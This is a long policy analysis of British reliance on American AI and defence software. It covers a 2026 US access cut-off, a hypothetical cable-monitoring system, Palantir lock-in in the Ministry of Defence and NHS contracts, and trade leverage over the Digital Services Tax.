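The comparison with Ukraine is weak in other ways. Ukraine was not a treaty ally of the United States, and it depended on American help in a war for survival. Britain belongs to NATO and to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing arrangement with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Britain also supplies intelligence to the United States and lets American forces use bases on its territory, so the United States would lose more from a similar pause. The Trump administration stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine to push it towards negotiations, whereas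 British users lost Fable 5 under an order that covered all foreigners.

Intelligence also goes out of date faster than software. A report on where Russian troops are today is nearly useless next week, so Ukraine could not have protected itself by stockpiling intelligence. Britain can store a copy of an AI model, if the supplier allows it, and the copy will keep working as before.

### A hypothetical system for protecting undersea cables

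How much a cut-off would matter depends on the system's design. Suppose that Britain and the United States build an AI system to flag suspicious ships near undersea cables. In January 2025 a British-led group of northern European countries activated a real system of this kind, Nordic Warden, which uses AI to assess the risk from individual ships. The details that follow are invented and do not describe Nordic Warden or any project in the partnership.

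The imaginary system watches 300 ships at a time. It combines the positions that ships broadcast with radar and satellite images to find ships that slow down over a cable, switch off their transmitters or seem to be dragging their anchors. An American model picks out the ten most suspicious ships for four British officers to check. Each ship takes one officer three minutes, so the checks take half an hour of work in total, or under eight minutes if the officers share the work equally.

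**If the model runs on an American company's servers**, a cut-off takes effect at the next request. The officers can still see every ship on radar, but they no longer know which ten to examine first. Checking all 300 would take 15 hours of work. Four people would need three hours and 45 minutes, during which a ship at eight knots would cover 30 nautical miles. The officers could instead use simple rules, such as flagging every ship that slows down above a cable. These would catch a clumsy saboteur but probably produce more false alarms. Britain would lose much of its warning, but the cables would keep working.

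**If the model runs in Britain but the supplier stops updating it**, the officers might notice nothing for weeks. Over time, hostile crews might learn to broadcast false positions in a way that the old model did not recognise, and attackers might find security holes that nobody in Britain could repair. British staff could add new cables to the map themselves if the software let them. However, some commercial software regularly contacts its supplier to confirm that the customer's licence is valid, and stops working if it gets no reply. Losing the supplier of such software could be as sudden as losing a remote model.

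**If British forces hold the model on their own computers and can maintain it**, they can keep using it after the supplier leaves. They would need the trained parameters, software that works without contacting the supplier, engineers who can retrain the model on new data and, eventually, replacement chips. American export rules could still restrict what Britain did with the model, because they cover transfers of American technology between foreign countries. Britain might be free to use the model itself but need permission to give a copy to Norway, for example.

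Even this version could fail quickly if most of its satellite images came from the United States, as the Ukrainian case suggests. The forces would need British or European images as a backup, or enough radar and patrol aircraft to manage without satellite images. A design that let staff switch to another model would also help. To hold the model locally, the forces would have to buy and protect the computers, and might have to use a less capable model than the newest American one. A smaller specialised model may well be good enough for picking ten ships out of 300.

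### Would Washington cut off a close ally?

Defenders of close ties can reply that the United States would hurt itself by cutting off Britain's access. American companies would lose customers, and American forces would lose some British help. If both countries' forces used the same cable-monitoring system, a failure on the British side would leave the Americans with less information too.

The June order supports part of this argument. It was expensive for the United States because Anthropic also had to withdraw Fable 5 from its American customers. Investors worried about further delays, and the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the government's involvement "hugely bearish" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). These costs may help explain why the restrictions ended after 18 days, but they did not stop the administration from imposing the restrictions in the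 first place.

Washington could shut out foreigners with much less disruption at home next time if companies learn to check nationality or the government restricts a model before its release. American customers lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners quickly enough. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations from the start, so no foreign customer lost a service it was already using, and few Americans had reason to complain.

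Critics of the administration also warned that its policy would push other countries towards Chinese AI. Use of Chinese open-weight models surged in June, but Axios linked this to companies trying to cut costs, so it is weak evidence that the restrictions drove customers away. British forces would also be reluctant to send military data to a Chinese company, which makes the threat to take their business elsewhere less convincing.

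A second reply, which has some merit, is that Britain may get better access by working with the United States than alone. When Washington began to restore Mythos 5 in June, it started with organisations it trusted that defended critical infrastructure. A partnership with the US defence department to protect British infrastructure could help British bodies join such a group. The October decision on the AI Security Institute also shows that Washington can reverse a restriction that affects Britain. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, described the decision as "a big win for the UK", though it is unclear whether British lobbying caused it.

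The institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release, but British users still lost the model three days after launch. The first trusted partners to regain access to Mythos 5 were American. The White House's request to withhold new models from the institute became public just after the two governments had announced closer cooperation. The official's reason, that the developers were American companies, would apply to any ally.

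None of these cases involved the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the American body in the new partnership. Through military contracts, it may be able to offer British forces more secure access than the White House allowed civilian testers. But the office is part of the Department of War, which, according to Just Security, designated Anthropic a risk to its supply chain in February. If a joint system had relied on Claude, a dispute between the American government and an American company could have forced both countries to replace it.

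Cooperation has given Britain early access to some models and may have helped it regain access after an interruption, but it has not protected British users from a general American order. That protection would require either written terms that kept a joint system running during such an order or a copy of the model that Britain could run without American permission.

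## How joint systems could make American suppliers hard to replace

Britain could have uninterrupted access to American AI for decades and still become more dependent on it, because each year of use can make a change of supplier more expensive. This is vendor lock-in: changing supplier costs so much that the customer stays even when it would rather leave. The argument that a military partnership leads there has four steps:

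1. Allied forces need systems that work together. If a British drone finds a submarine, the crew of an American ship nearby should see the report without anyone retyping it.
2. The quickest way to achieve this is often for both forces to buy the same product, because two copies of one program can already read each other's files.
3. Data, training and procedures then grow around the product. Analysts store years of sonar recordings in its format, and commanders write plans that assume it will be there.
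4. Replacing the product now means converting the data, rebuilding the connected software and retraining the staff while operations continue. The customer renews the contract instead.

A series of reasonable decisions can leave the armed forces with only one possible supplier. One official may be right to buy the common product, and another may be right to renew the contract three years later.

### The Ministry of Defence's contracts

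The Ministry of Defence has already reached the fourth step with Palantir, an American company whose software combines data from many sources for governments, armed forces and businesses. Tussell's *Palantir Technologies UK Ltd / UK MoD Enterprise Agreement*, an entry in a database of public contracts, records an earlier three-year agreement worth up to £75.2 million, covering use at every security classification. On 30 December 2025 the ministry signed a £240.6 million follow-on agreement, which runs from April 2026 to March 2029.

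The new agreement is worth more than three times as much as the old one over the same number of years. The increase may reflect much heavier use of the software by the ministry rather than higher prices, but heavier use would also make Palantir harder to replace.

The ministry awarded the new contract without a competition. The Ministry of Defence (2025) explained why in *UK5*, a notice it published thirteen days before signing. Changing supplier would mean rebuilding the data architecture, getting security accreditation for the new systems and retraining staff. The ministry also expected a change to reduce its capability, make it harder to work with allies and disrupt ongoing operations. Only Palantir could license the existing architecture or fully support it.

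The ministry's own account of its position contains most of the four-step argument. The notice describes the software as "interoperable with NATO and other allied nations Palantir systems". In this case, allied forces can work together partly because they have bought from the same company.

Luke Pollard, the defence minister, defended the award in written answers to the Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley, UK Defence Journal reported. He cited two provisions of the Procurement Act 2023. One allows a direct award when, for technical reasons, only one supplier can do the work and there is no reasonable alternative. The other allows a department to keep an existing supplier when a replacement would be incompatible and cause disproportionate technical difficulties.

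This is a reasonable defence of the 2025 decision, when an abrupt change could have harmed live operations. But Pollard's successor could make the same argument in 2029, with three more years of data and training to support it. The ministry will have a real choice then only if it prepares to leave beforehand.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the ministry pays its supplier £20 million a year, a rival offers an equally good product for £15 million a year, and switching would cost £40 million. Over a three-year contract, the rival would save the ministry £15 million in fees, much less than the cost of switching. The existing supplier could raise its price to about £28 million a year before switching became cheaper over those three years.

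If the ministry cut the cost of moving to £20 million, the existing supplier could charge only about £21.7 million before switching became cheaper. Preparing to leave can therefore save money even if the ministry stays. The calculation also depends on how far ahead officials look. At the original prices, the rival would save £50 million over ten years, which would justify spending £40 million to move, but over three years the move would lose money.

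Little has been published about how the Ministry of Defence could leave Palantir. According to its *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026), officials will check every three months that the platform is available, that Palantir responds to faults in time and that it meets the needs of particular programmes. They will also monitor social commitments such as creating jobs. None of these checks covers whether the ministry could move its data or change supplier.

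The contract may contain terms on who owns the tools that British staff build on the platform and how much help Palantir must give if the ministry leaves, but outsiders cannot tell without the full text. The ministry offered to release a redacted copy on request 90 days after the award, which would have been around the end of March 2026.

Even less is public about the ministry's contracts with American cloud companies. The clearest known example is the £400 million commitment to Google's platform, but the terms for moving data off the platform do not appear to be public.

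### What MPs found in June 2026

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee criticised the government's approach to lock-in a month before its warning about losing access to AI. *Rewiring the state*, its report of 3 June 2026 on digital government as a whole, found that the public sector depended on a small number of large suppliers, such as Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The committee thought the government seemed "worryingly comfortable" with this.

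Palantir worried the committee most because of its central roles in health and defence. The MPs wanted the government to remain able to choose between suppliers, especially in health care and national security. *UK lawmakers call on government to ditch Palantir NHS contract* (Clark, 2026) reports that the MPs said their objection was neither ideological nor about the quality of Palantir's products.

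Good software can be harder to replace than bad software because people use it for more of their work.

The committee was less successful at keeping ideology out of its argument. It found a "clear mismatch with UK values", citing a remark by Palantir's co-founder Peter Thiel that the British public's affection for the National Health Service (NHS) was "Stockholm syndrome". *Palantir Contracts Have Become ‘An Unacceptable Point of Weakness,’ UK Politicians Warn* reports that Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's European business, had told the committee in July 2025 that the company takes no political positions. A supplier's politics matter more when the customer cannot leave, but a British supplier with agreeable politics could also make itself impossible to replace.

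Much of the committee's evidence on competition came from cloud computing, on which the government spends about £10 billion a year. In March 2026, HM Revenue & Customs, the tax authority, gave AWS a ten-year contract worth £472 million. Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip* reported that AWS was the only bidder. A single bid leaves the buyer with little bargaining power, though it does not prove lock-in, since rivals can stay away for other reasons.

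Onwurah, the committee's chair, told Khalili that lock-in leads over time to "more expensive and worse services". She also feared that an entrenched supplier could threaten to withhold its service.

The committee made several recommendations:

- The government should use a break clause in 2027 to end Palantir's main NHS contract, and publish a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026.
- It should replace Palantir's platform with one built inside the NHS or by British-owned companies based in Britain.
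- The Ministry of Defence should explain why it gave Palantir its £240 million contract without a competition.
- Public bodies should have to prefer open standards and open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and adapt.
- The Government Digital Service, which oversees government technology, should set targets for using a wider range of suppliers.

McCluggage, a former government IT official, argued in *Forget Palantir, Microsoft is the government’s real tech problem* that the committee had picked the wrong main target because Microsoft's hold on government systems matters more. If he is right, ministers could suffer great political damage by removing Palantir and still leave most of the dependence in place.

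The government welcomed the report but did not accept its recommendations. According to Healthcare Management's *MPs urge Government to cancel Palantir's NHS contract*, a spokesperson said ministers were already acting to reduce reliance on any single technology supplier, and that the NHS platform was joining up care and speeding up cancer diagnoses. Palantir replied that the NHS had appointed it in line with procurement rules and still controlled all the data, according to a Sky News report carried by Manx Radio.

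Palantir's reply only partly answers the concern about lock-in. A customer that controls its data can leave more easily, but it may still have to rebuild years of work. Palantir's listing on the government's Digital Marketplace also advertises an "open, modular architecture" with interfaces that let other programs exchange data with its software. These features should make switching suppliers cheaper, but they would not make a tool built inside Palantir's software run elsewhere.

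### Trying to leave the NHS contract

The NHS contract is a good test of whether exit terms prevent lock-in, because officials tried to include them from the start. A group of companies led by Palantir supplies the Federated Data Platform, which connects data held in different NHS systems for tasks such as scheduling operations. The contract is worth up to £330 million over seven years.

NHS England's *Contract explainer* lists the protections. The NHS committed to only three years, from March 2024, with options to extend by two years and then by one year twice. It can export its data at any time. It owns the data model, which defines how the different kinds of data fit together, and its own staff build and maintain many of the tools. Patient records stay in separate systems. But Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, the product underneath the platform, so anything that relies on Foundry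 would have to be rebuilt elsewhere.

Ministers still decided not to leave Palantir's NHS contract at the first opportunity, in March 2027. On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith told MPs that the government would extend it by two years. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government will begin buying a replacement in the second half of 2027, which should take 18 months. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said the next system should avoid dependence on any single technology. Foreign companies will be able to bid for the new contract, but he did not say whether Palantir could.

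One reason for the extension appears to have been a lack of time. The Financial Times reported that a government review had found it impractical to replace Palantir within four months. In *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, Hegarty (2026), who works for the campaign group Foxglove, called this "nonsense" and pointed out that Palantir must provide up to 24 months of support after the contract ends.

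Both may be right. Four months is a short time to replace a national data platform, but ministers could have started earlier. If they had begun an 18-month process when the committee reported in June 2026, they could have chosen a new supplier by December 2027. If Hegarty has read the contract correctly, Palantir would then have to support the old platform for another 15 months while the new one took over.

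Ministers may also have kept Palantir because they valued the platform. The evidence for its benefits is weaker than their statements suggest. NHS England has admitted that its figures cannot establish cause and effect. According to Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform*, the government also accepts that some NHS trusts, which run hospitals, already have systems with capabilities beyond the platform's. Alternatives therefore exist for at least part of the work.

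The new timetable leaves little room for delay. The two-year extension ends in March 2029, so an 18-month process that starts after September 2027 would finish too late, even without counting the time needed to install the replacement. The government could then use its remaining options to keep Palantir until March 2031. Foxglove has reason to be cautious about the promised ending, which Hegarty (2026) described only as something that "could" happen in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*.

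A military AI system would probably be harder to leave than the NHS platform. A replacement would need security accreditation, and the armed forces could not suspend operations while they tested it. A right to leave a joint UK–US system would be much more useful if someone had a budget and a deadline for preparing to use that right.

### A proposed law on overseas technology

In June 2026, MPs tried to make the government look for these problems earlier by proposing an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would update the security duties of organisations that provide essential and digital services. The amendment would have required ministers to publish a strategy assessing the risks of relying on overseas technology in critical infrastructure, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs call for UK government to back sovereign IT* (2026).

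The Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins tabled the amendment. Her supporters included Clive Lewis of Labour and the Green MPs Siân Berry and Adrian Ramsay, according to *MPs urged to vote for a Digital Sovereignty strategy*, a statement by the campaign group Open Rights Group, which backed the proposal. Twenty MPs supported the amendment, which would have given ministers 12 months to publish a digital sovereignty strategy, according to *MPs propose a comprehensive UK digital sovereignty strategy* by the technology company Okoone. The strategy would have covered hardware, software, supply chains and procurement.

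On 24 February, MPs in committee debated an earlier, less demanding proposal. New clause 13 would have required a statement on foreign interference in critical systems and steps to assess whether Britain needed a digital sovereignty strategy. According to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026), the clause's sponsor argued that the government should explain whose technology Britain would rely on as well as how it would fight cyber-attacks.

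It is unclear how the minister answered the June amendment or whether MPs voted on it, and there is no sign that the government accepted it. Later, in the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the Bill's provisions on digital services. UK Parliament's list of proposed amendments, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, describes their amendment as a way to probe what the Bill's definition covers.

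The June amendment would have been useful because it would have made ministers identify which systems they could not replace, and how long a replacement would take, before a contract renewal forced them to decide. It would not have cancelled any contracts or stopped anyone from buying American software. Ministers could object that publishing the results would help hostile states, as Starmer did about a list of essential technologies. The committee's answer to him, that the details could be shared with MPs in confidence, would work here too.

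### Sharing standards instead of products

The best place to break the chain is between its first two steps, because forces can work together without buying the same product. NATO countries use rifles from different manufacturers, but many of the rifles fire the same 5.56 mm cartridge because the allies agreed on a standard for the ammunition and let each country choose its own rifle.

Britain and the United States could do something similar with AI that detects threats at sea. They could agree on a format for warnings that covers what was detected, where and when, by which sensor and with what confidence. Britain could then produce its warnings with one model and the United States with another. If Britain changed its model, American forces would still receive warnings in the same format, so they would not have to change anything.

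The British system would need similar flexibility internally. Engineers would have to be able to remove the AI model without rebuilding the maps, databases and screens around it. Britain would also need to keep its sensor data and records in a format that other companies' software could read. Otherwise, it might be able to exchange warnings with the Americans but still be unable to leave its own supplier.

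Even with standards, changing supplier would take work. Two models can make different mistakes, and a score of 90 per cent from one may not mean the same as 90 per cent from the other. British forces would need their own test data to compare the models and decide when a warning needed attention. They would also have to retrain staff who had learned when to distrust the old model.

Agreeing on a standard takes time too, and users often want features it does not cover. If British officers come to rely on a feature only one company offers, Britain is locked in again, even though the basic warnings still follow the standard. A company that helps write a standard may also shape it around its own product.

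Other governments are trying this approach, including Germany's, which promotes open standards and open-source software through public bodies such as its Centre for Digital Sovereignty, according to Open Rights Group's *Digital Sovereignty Cybersecurity Bill Briefing* (2026). If the company maintaining an open-source program leaves, a government can hire another to take over. Britain could draw on these efforts, though they do not show that the approach works for secret military systems.

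Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, warned in the institute's *How the UK will fight wars in the age of ‘killer robots’* (2026) that some of the British armed forces' essential programs are decades old, do not connect to each other and are difficult to update. An American product that connected them could be a great improvement. Keeping the old systems would not make Britain independent either, since few people may know how to maintain or replace them.

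The September announcement does not specify whether the two governments have chosen shared standards, a single American product or a mixture of the two. The promise of "trusted, interoperable capabilities" would fit any of these. Development "on both sides of the Atlantic" could still involve a single American product, because British companies could build parts that work only with an American platform.

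### The military case for integration

Supporters of closer integration have a strong argument about speed. In his June speech launching Taskforce RAID, Knighton said that forces that keep up with new AI models, which appear every six months or quicker, will have a clear advantage. "If we don't, we'll lose," he said, according to City AM's *UK defence chief*. He also said that some intelligence work that used to take weeks now takes hours.

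If Britain spent two years developing its own version of a system that it could buy from the United States immediately, it would miss about four rounds of new models at Knighton's pace. Its forces would have less warning of threats during that time, and in a war people could die as a result. The harm from lock-in would come later and is less certain, so the ministry could reasonably accept that risk when the need is urgent.

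Integration could also bring the lower costs and export sales that the Chinese military newspaper predicted, since the United States buys far more military technology than Britain.

Working with NATO is probably the most important military benefit. Britain expects to fight any major war alongside allies, and a British system that could not send them a target's position would be of limited use, however independent it was. Some allies already use Palantir's software, which gives the Ministry of Defence a practical reason to use it too. Leaving Palantir would cost money, and it would also weaken Britain militarily unless Britain and those allies could exchange the same information in another way.

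However, Knighton's argument is also a reason to avoid lock-in. The best new model may come from one company this year and another the next, and a force whose data and software work only with one company's models must wait for that company to catch up. Moving quickly and avoiding lock-in conflict mainly at the start, when engineers need time to agree on interfaces but officials want the system in service.

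The export argument also depends on how the partners build their systems. A British company that builds its product to a shared standard can sell it to any country that uses the standard. But if the product contains American technology, the company may need the US government's permission to sell it abroad. Closer integration could therefore open the American market while making some other sales harder.

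Replacing an American supplier also requires a competitor to switch to. In a survey by techUK, a trade body for technology companies, 73 per cent of defence technology firms said market conditions had worsened over the previous year. The same proportion had seen contracts suspended or cancelled in the past six months, City AM reported. techUK has an interest in pressing for more spending, but if potential British rivals go out of business before the contract ends in 2029, the ministry may again find that only Palantir can do the work.

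### The comparison with Trident

People usually answer fears about relying on American military technology by citing Trident, Britain's nuclear deterrent. Britain builds its own submarines and warheads, and the government says Britain can fire the American-maintained missiles without Washington's permission. The missiles steer by their own instruments and by sighting stars, so they need no American signal to reach their targets.

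The Trident Commission, an independent British inquiry, concluded in 2014 that if the United States withdrew its cooperation completely, Britain's nuclear deterrent would probably last for months rather than years. That is long enough to matter in a crisis but too short for Britain to develop its own missile.

Britain could have the same kind of independence with an American AI model if its forces held their own copy. It could also make the most sensitive parts itself and buy others, as it did with Trident. The missile arrangement rests on the Polaris Sales Agreement, a published 1963 treaty that the two governments later extended to Trident, but the AI partnership has no published equivalent.

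The Trident comparison is weaker on updates. A well-maintained Trident missile does much the same job from one year to the next, while an AI model becomes less useful as opponents learn to deceive it. By Knighton's standard, a model may already be behind after six months without an update.

How long a model stays useful without updates depends on its job. One that recognises ordinary cargo ships on radar might last for years, while one that identifies enemy radio signals could need new data within weeks. Permission to keep using an old copy of the second model would be of little use unless British engineers were also able and legally allowed to retrain it.

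Trident is also an example of lock-in. Britain has relied on American submarine-launched missiles since the 1960s, and its next submarines, the Dreadnought class, will carry Trident too. British and American engineers designed a common missile compartment for the Dreadnought and the new American submarines. This saved both countries from designing their own, but it would make it hard for a future British government to switch to a different missile, even if one were available.

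## How dependence could weaken Britain's bargaining position

A government that supplies technology can gain from another country's dependence without cutting off the supply. If British ministers fear that refusing an American demand could mean losing AI they cannot replace, they may give way, even on an unrelated matter such as a tax. Washington may not need to make a threat if both sides know what Britain could lose.

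Suppose, using invented figures, that losing American AI would cost Britain £10 billion, and that ministers see a one in ten chance of losing it if they keep a tax Washington dislikes. The expected cost of keeping the tax is then £1 billion. If the tax raises £800 million, they would do better to drop it. But if Britain had a fallback that cut the damage to £2 billion, the expected cost would fall to £200 million and ministers could keep the tax, so the fallback would strengthen Britain's bargaining position even if Britain never used it.

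To show that dependence on American technology has weakened Britain's bargaining position, a critic would need evidence that the United States made a demand, tied it to the supply of that technology, and won a concession. The tie to technology is the hardest to establish, because the United States may back a demand with tariffs instead, which exploit Britain's need for American customers rather than its need for American AI.

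### The Tech Prosperity Deal

The best test so far is the Tech Prosperity Deal, which the two governments signed at Chequers on 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit and a year before Burnham announced the defence partnership. It is a memorandum of understanding on AI, civil nuclear power, fusion and quantum technology. On AI, the governments planned to conduct joint research, provide shared computing power for scientists, and promote American and British exports of chips, data centres and models. They also intended to cooperate on critical national infrastructure and cyber security.

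Britain accepted in writing in 2025 that cooperation with the United States on technology would depend on trade. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain (2025), the technology deal would take effect "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a trade agreement from May 2025. The memorandum created no legal obligations and committed neither government to spend money. It also did not require either country to change its laws or trade rules, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025).

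American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside the memorandum, mostly in AI infrastructure. Microsoft promised £22 billion of it, according to RUSI's *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*. Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, also pledged investment. The £150 billion figure in some accounts covers investment in all industries announced during the state visit.

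### Why the deal stalled

Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, suspended the deal in late 2025 to press Britain on other matters, according to The Times's August 2026 interview with him, translated by the Russian state site InoSMI. Accounts of what he wanted differ. Megan Kirkwood, in Tech Policy Press, lists British restrictions on American farm products, online safety rules and digital taxes (Kirkwood, 2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*). ITPro's *UK's 'Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* adds trade barriers affecting cars, pharmaceuticals and steel. The Times also mentions a demand about daylight saving time, probably because the two countries change their clocks on different dates.

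The suspension is good evidence that Washington will withhold cooperation on technology to win trade concessions. However, British users kept their access to American models, and British companies could still buy American chips. Britain lost joint projects that had barely begun, so it had much less reason to concede than if it had lost a working system.

Some of the promised investment has also fallen through. In April 2026 OpenAI shelved Stargate UK, its plan for AI data centres in Britain. The National (2026) reported that energy costs and regulation were blamed, and put British electricity prices about 75 per cent above their pre-2021 level. These reasons are mainly commercial, so the decision is not evidence that the US government was punishing Britain.

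Reports on the government talks have conflicted. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that they had restarted, but in April The National said it understood that Trump had frozen them. In July, Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) described the deal as reportedly still "on ice". By 27 October, Kirkwood wrote, the deal had "tentatively returned to the negotiating table", although efforts to settle the disputes over tax and online safety were still stalled. There is no sign that the two governments had completed the deal by early December.

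The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Sweden (2026) offers similar terms. Comparing Sweden with Britain does not settle which British policy mattered most. Sweden has no digital services tax, which might suggest that Britain's tax was the obstacle, but it also applies the European Union's rules on online content, which the Trump administration dislikes as well.

### The Digital Services Tax

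Britain's Digital Services Tax takes 2 per cent of the revenue that search engines, social media platforms and online marketplaces earn from British users. A group of companies pays it only if these services bring in more than £500 million worldwide, including more than £25 million from British users. The tax raised £808 million in 2024–25, more than twice as much as three years earlier, according to the UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025). Bloomberg Tax's *Digital Services Tax Revenue in UK to Hit £1.4 Billion by 2031* (2025) reports that the government's fiscal watchdog expects the tax to raise £1.4 billion a year by 2030–31.

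The White House considers Britain's digital services tax discriminatory because almost all the companies that pay it are American, according to The Spectator's *Will Britain back down on the digital services tax?* (2026). The tax does not apply to sales of access to AI models, but two of its main targets, Google and Amazon, also sell cloud computing to the British government, so Britain is taxing some of the suppliers it relies on.

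Trump made the most direct public connection between such taxes and technology in August 2025, when he threatened countries that had digital taxes or regulations with higher tariffs and restrictions on exports of American technology and chips. He threatened Britain with a tariff over its digital tax the following April, and *Trump threatens "big tariff" on UK over digital tax* (Coates, 2026) recalled the earlier threat of export controls. The 2025 threat did not single out Britain, and there is no sign that the United States restricted exports to Britain because of the tax.

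In April 2026, during a rift over the Iran war, Trump said he would put a "big tariff" on Britain unless it dropped its digital services tax, Sutherland (2026) reported. *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants* (Ingham, 2026) reported that in June he threatened a 100 per cent tariff on any country with such a tax. He said the tariff would override existing trade deals. Greer told The Times in August that the president was not bluffing, but declined to set a deadline.

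A tariff that high would be a powerful threat even if Britain did not depend on American AI. Britain exports roughly £60 billion of goods to the United States each year. Losing 2 per cent of those sales would cost exporters £1.2 billion, more than the tax currently raises, though lost sales and lost tax revenue are not directly comparable. By late October the tax was still in force and the United States had not imposed the tariff.

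Canada conceded fully to American pressure over its 3 per cent digital tax. Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax in June 2025, and the Canadian government agreed to scrap it so that the talks could resume. The repeal became law in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Canada Officially Rescinds Its Digital Tax As Part of New Budget* (2026). By then Trump had broken off the talks again, in October 2025, over a television advertisement. In this case the United States used trade as leverage, rather than dependence on American technology.

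### The Online Safety Act

The second dispute is about the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires social media and search companies to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. It applies to foreign companies with users in Britain. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

American critics see parts of the Act as censorship, and Kirkwood suggests that online safety rules may be even more contentious than the tax. They may also be harder to bargain over. Negotiators can agree on a lower tax rate or a repeal date, but it is hard to compromise when one government thinks a platform must remove a post and the other sees removal as an attack on free speech. The British government does not appear to have publicly offered to weaken the Act.

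Britain might make concessions on regulation without being asked. RUSI warned in 2025 that courting American technology companies could jeopardise Britain's power to regulate them. Ministers who want a data centre, or fear losing one, may decide against a new rule before anyone in Washington objects. That would be a disadvantage of dependence, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether ministers were protecting the investment or sincerely believed the rule would harm economic growth.

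### Kirkwood, the campaigners and the government

Kirkwood worries mainly that Britain, in seeking closer ties with Washington, will give up some of its power to regulate technology for a deal whose benefits to Britain are uncertain. Before taking office, Burnham indicated that he would enforce technology rules more firmly and abandon the "tech boosterism" of Starmer's government. Kirkwood sees signs that he may instead make concessions to avoid tariffs. Her chief example is his government's willingness, reported in August, to discuss the Digital Services Tax.

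Campaigners had the same fear. On 21 September, the day before Burnham announced the defence partnership, more than 20 organisations, including the National Education Union and 38 Degrees, wrote to him and the chancellor, John Healey, urging them to keep the digital services tax. In the letter, which Tax Justice UK published as *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026), they argued that British lawmakers, not a US president, should set British taxes. They also asked for a higher rate, citing Spain and Austria, and for the tax to cover AI companies.

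Extending the tax to AI companies would make sense if they start earning large revenues in Britain while paying little tax there. It would also tie the tax dispute much more closely to Britain's supply of AI, because Britain would be taxing companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic directly for their AI. If Britain has no good substitute for their models, it would be in a stronger position to extend the tax after building one.

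The government's stated position on the digital services tax has changed less than its critics suggest. In April the Treasury called the tax "fair" and "proportionate" and said it was still negotiating a wider economic deal, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Defends Digital Services Tax as Fair Amid Trump Tariff Threat* (2026). In August the government signalled that it might reconsider the tax (Ventura, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026), but Politico reported that it intended to replace the tax once a global solution was in place. Britain has described the tax as temporary since introducing it in 2020, and has long promised to remove it after countries agree on how to share the right to tax digital companies.

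The August statement was therefore a small concession at most. If ministers stick to their condition, Washington could end the tax by accepting an international agreement, though the campaigners blame it for derailing the negotiations. Repealing the tax before any agreement would be a much clearer sign that American pressure had worked.

Britain has already made a concession on another tax. In 2025 it and the rest of the G7 agreed to exempt American multinationals from parts of the global minimum tax. TaxWatch's *Has the Chancellor agreed a $6 billion tax break* estimates that this could save big American technology companies around $6 billion a year worldwide. Members of Congress had threatened a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies, so this pressure did not depend on AI either.

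### Whether the defence partnership was part of a bargain

The public evidence does not show that the United States made the defence partnership conditional on the Digital Services Tax or the Online Safety Act. None of the known episodes meets all three parts of the test.

| Episode | American demand | Link to technology supply | British concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's threat, August 2025 | End digital taxes and rules that affect American companies | A threat to restrict exports of technology and chips | None known |
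| Suspension of the Tech Prosperity Deal, late 2025 | Changes on trade, tax and online safety | Washington held back joint projects, but not models or chips | None known |
| Tariff threats, April to August 2026 | Scrap the Digital Services Tax | None known | Willingness to discuss the tax |
| Defence partnership, September 2026 | None known | None known | None known |

The threat of a 100 per cent tariff is enough to explain why the government offered to discuss the tax, although the timing could look suspicious because the offer came a month before it announced the partnership. The two governments also began work on the partnership while both disputes were unresolved, so Washington probably did not insist on settling them first.

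It is harder to rule out a condition on the partnership's next steps. Outsiders know that the Tech Prosperity Deal depended on progress on trade only because the governments published the memorandum. Without a published text, they could not see a similar clause in the defence partnership. Ministers could answer this part of the criticism most simply by publishing the terms.

Washington would have had little leverage in September, because British forces were not yet using anything the partnership had produced. That leverage would grow as they came to rely on the joint systems. An American negotiator could then raise the tax during talks about renewing a licence, and British officials would understand the risk of refusing. The lack of a link today is therefore only modest reassurance about the 2030s.

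### Britain's own leverage

Britain also has things the United States wants, starting with its expertise in testing AI. The Tech Prosperity Deal aimed in part to strengthen ties between the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two bodies would exchange staff and methods for measuring what models can do, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025). This expertise gives Britain some influence, but the institute needs access to American models to do its work, and Washington has already tried once to delay that access.

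Intelligence and bases are harder for the United States to replace. The radar at RAF Fylingdales in Yorkshire helps warn it of missile attacks, and the joint base on Diego Garcia supports American operations across the Indian Ocean. These assets give Washington a strong reason to stay on good terms with London. They are less useful in an argument about a 2 per cent tax, because Britain relies on the same cooperation for its own defence and few people in Washington would believe a threat to end it. Trump threatened Britain with tariffs in April despite them.

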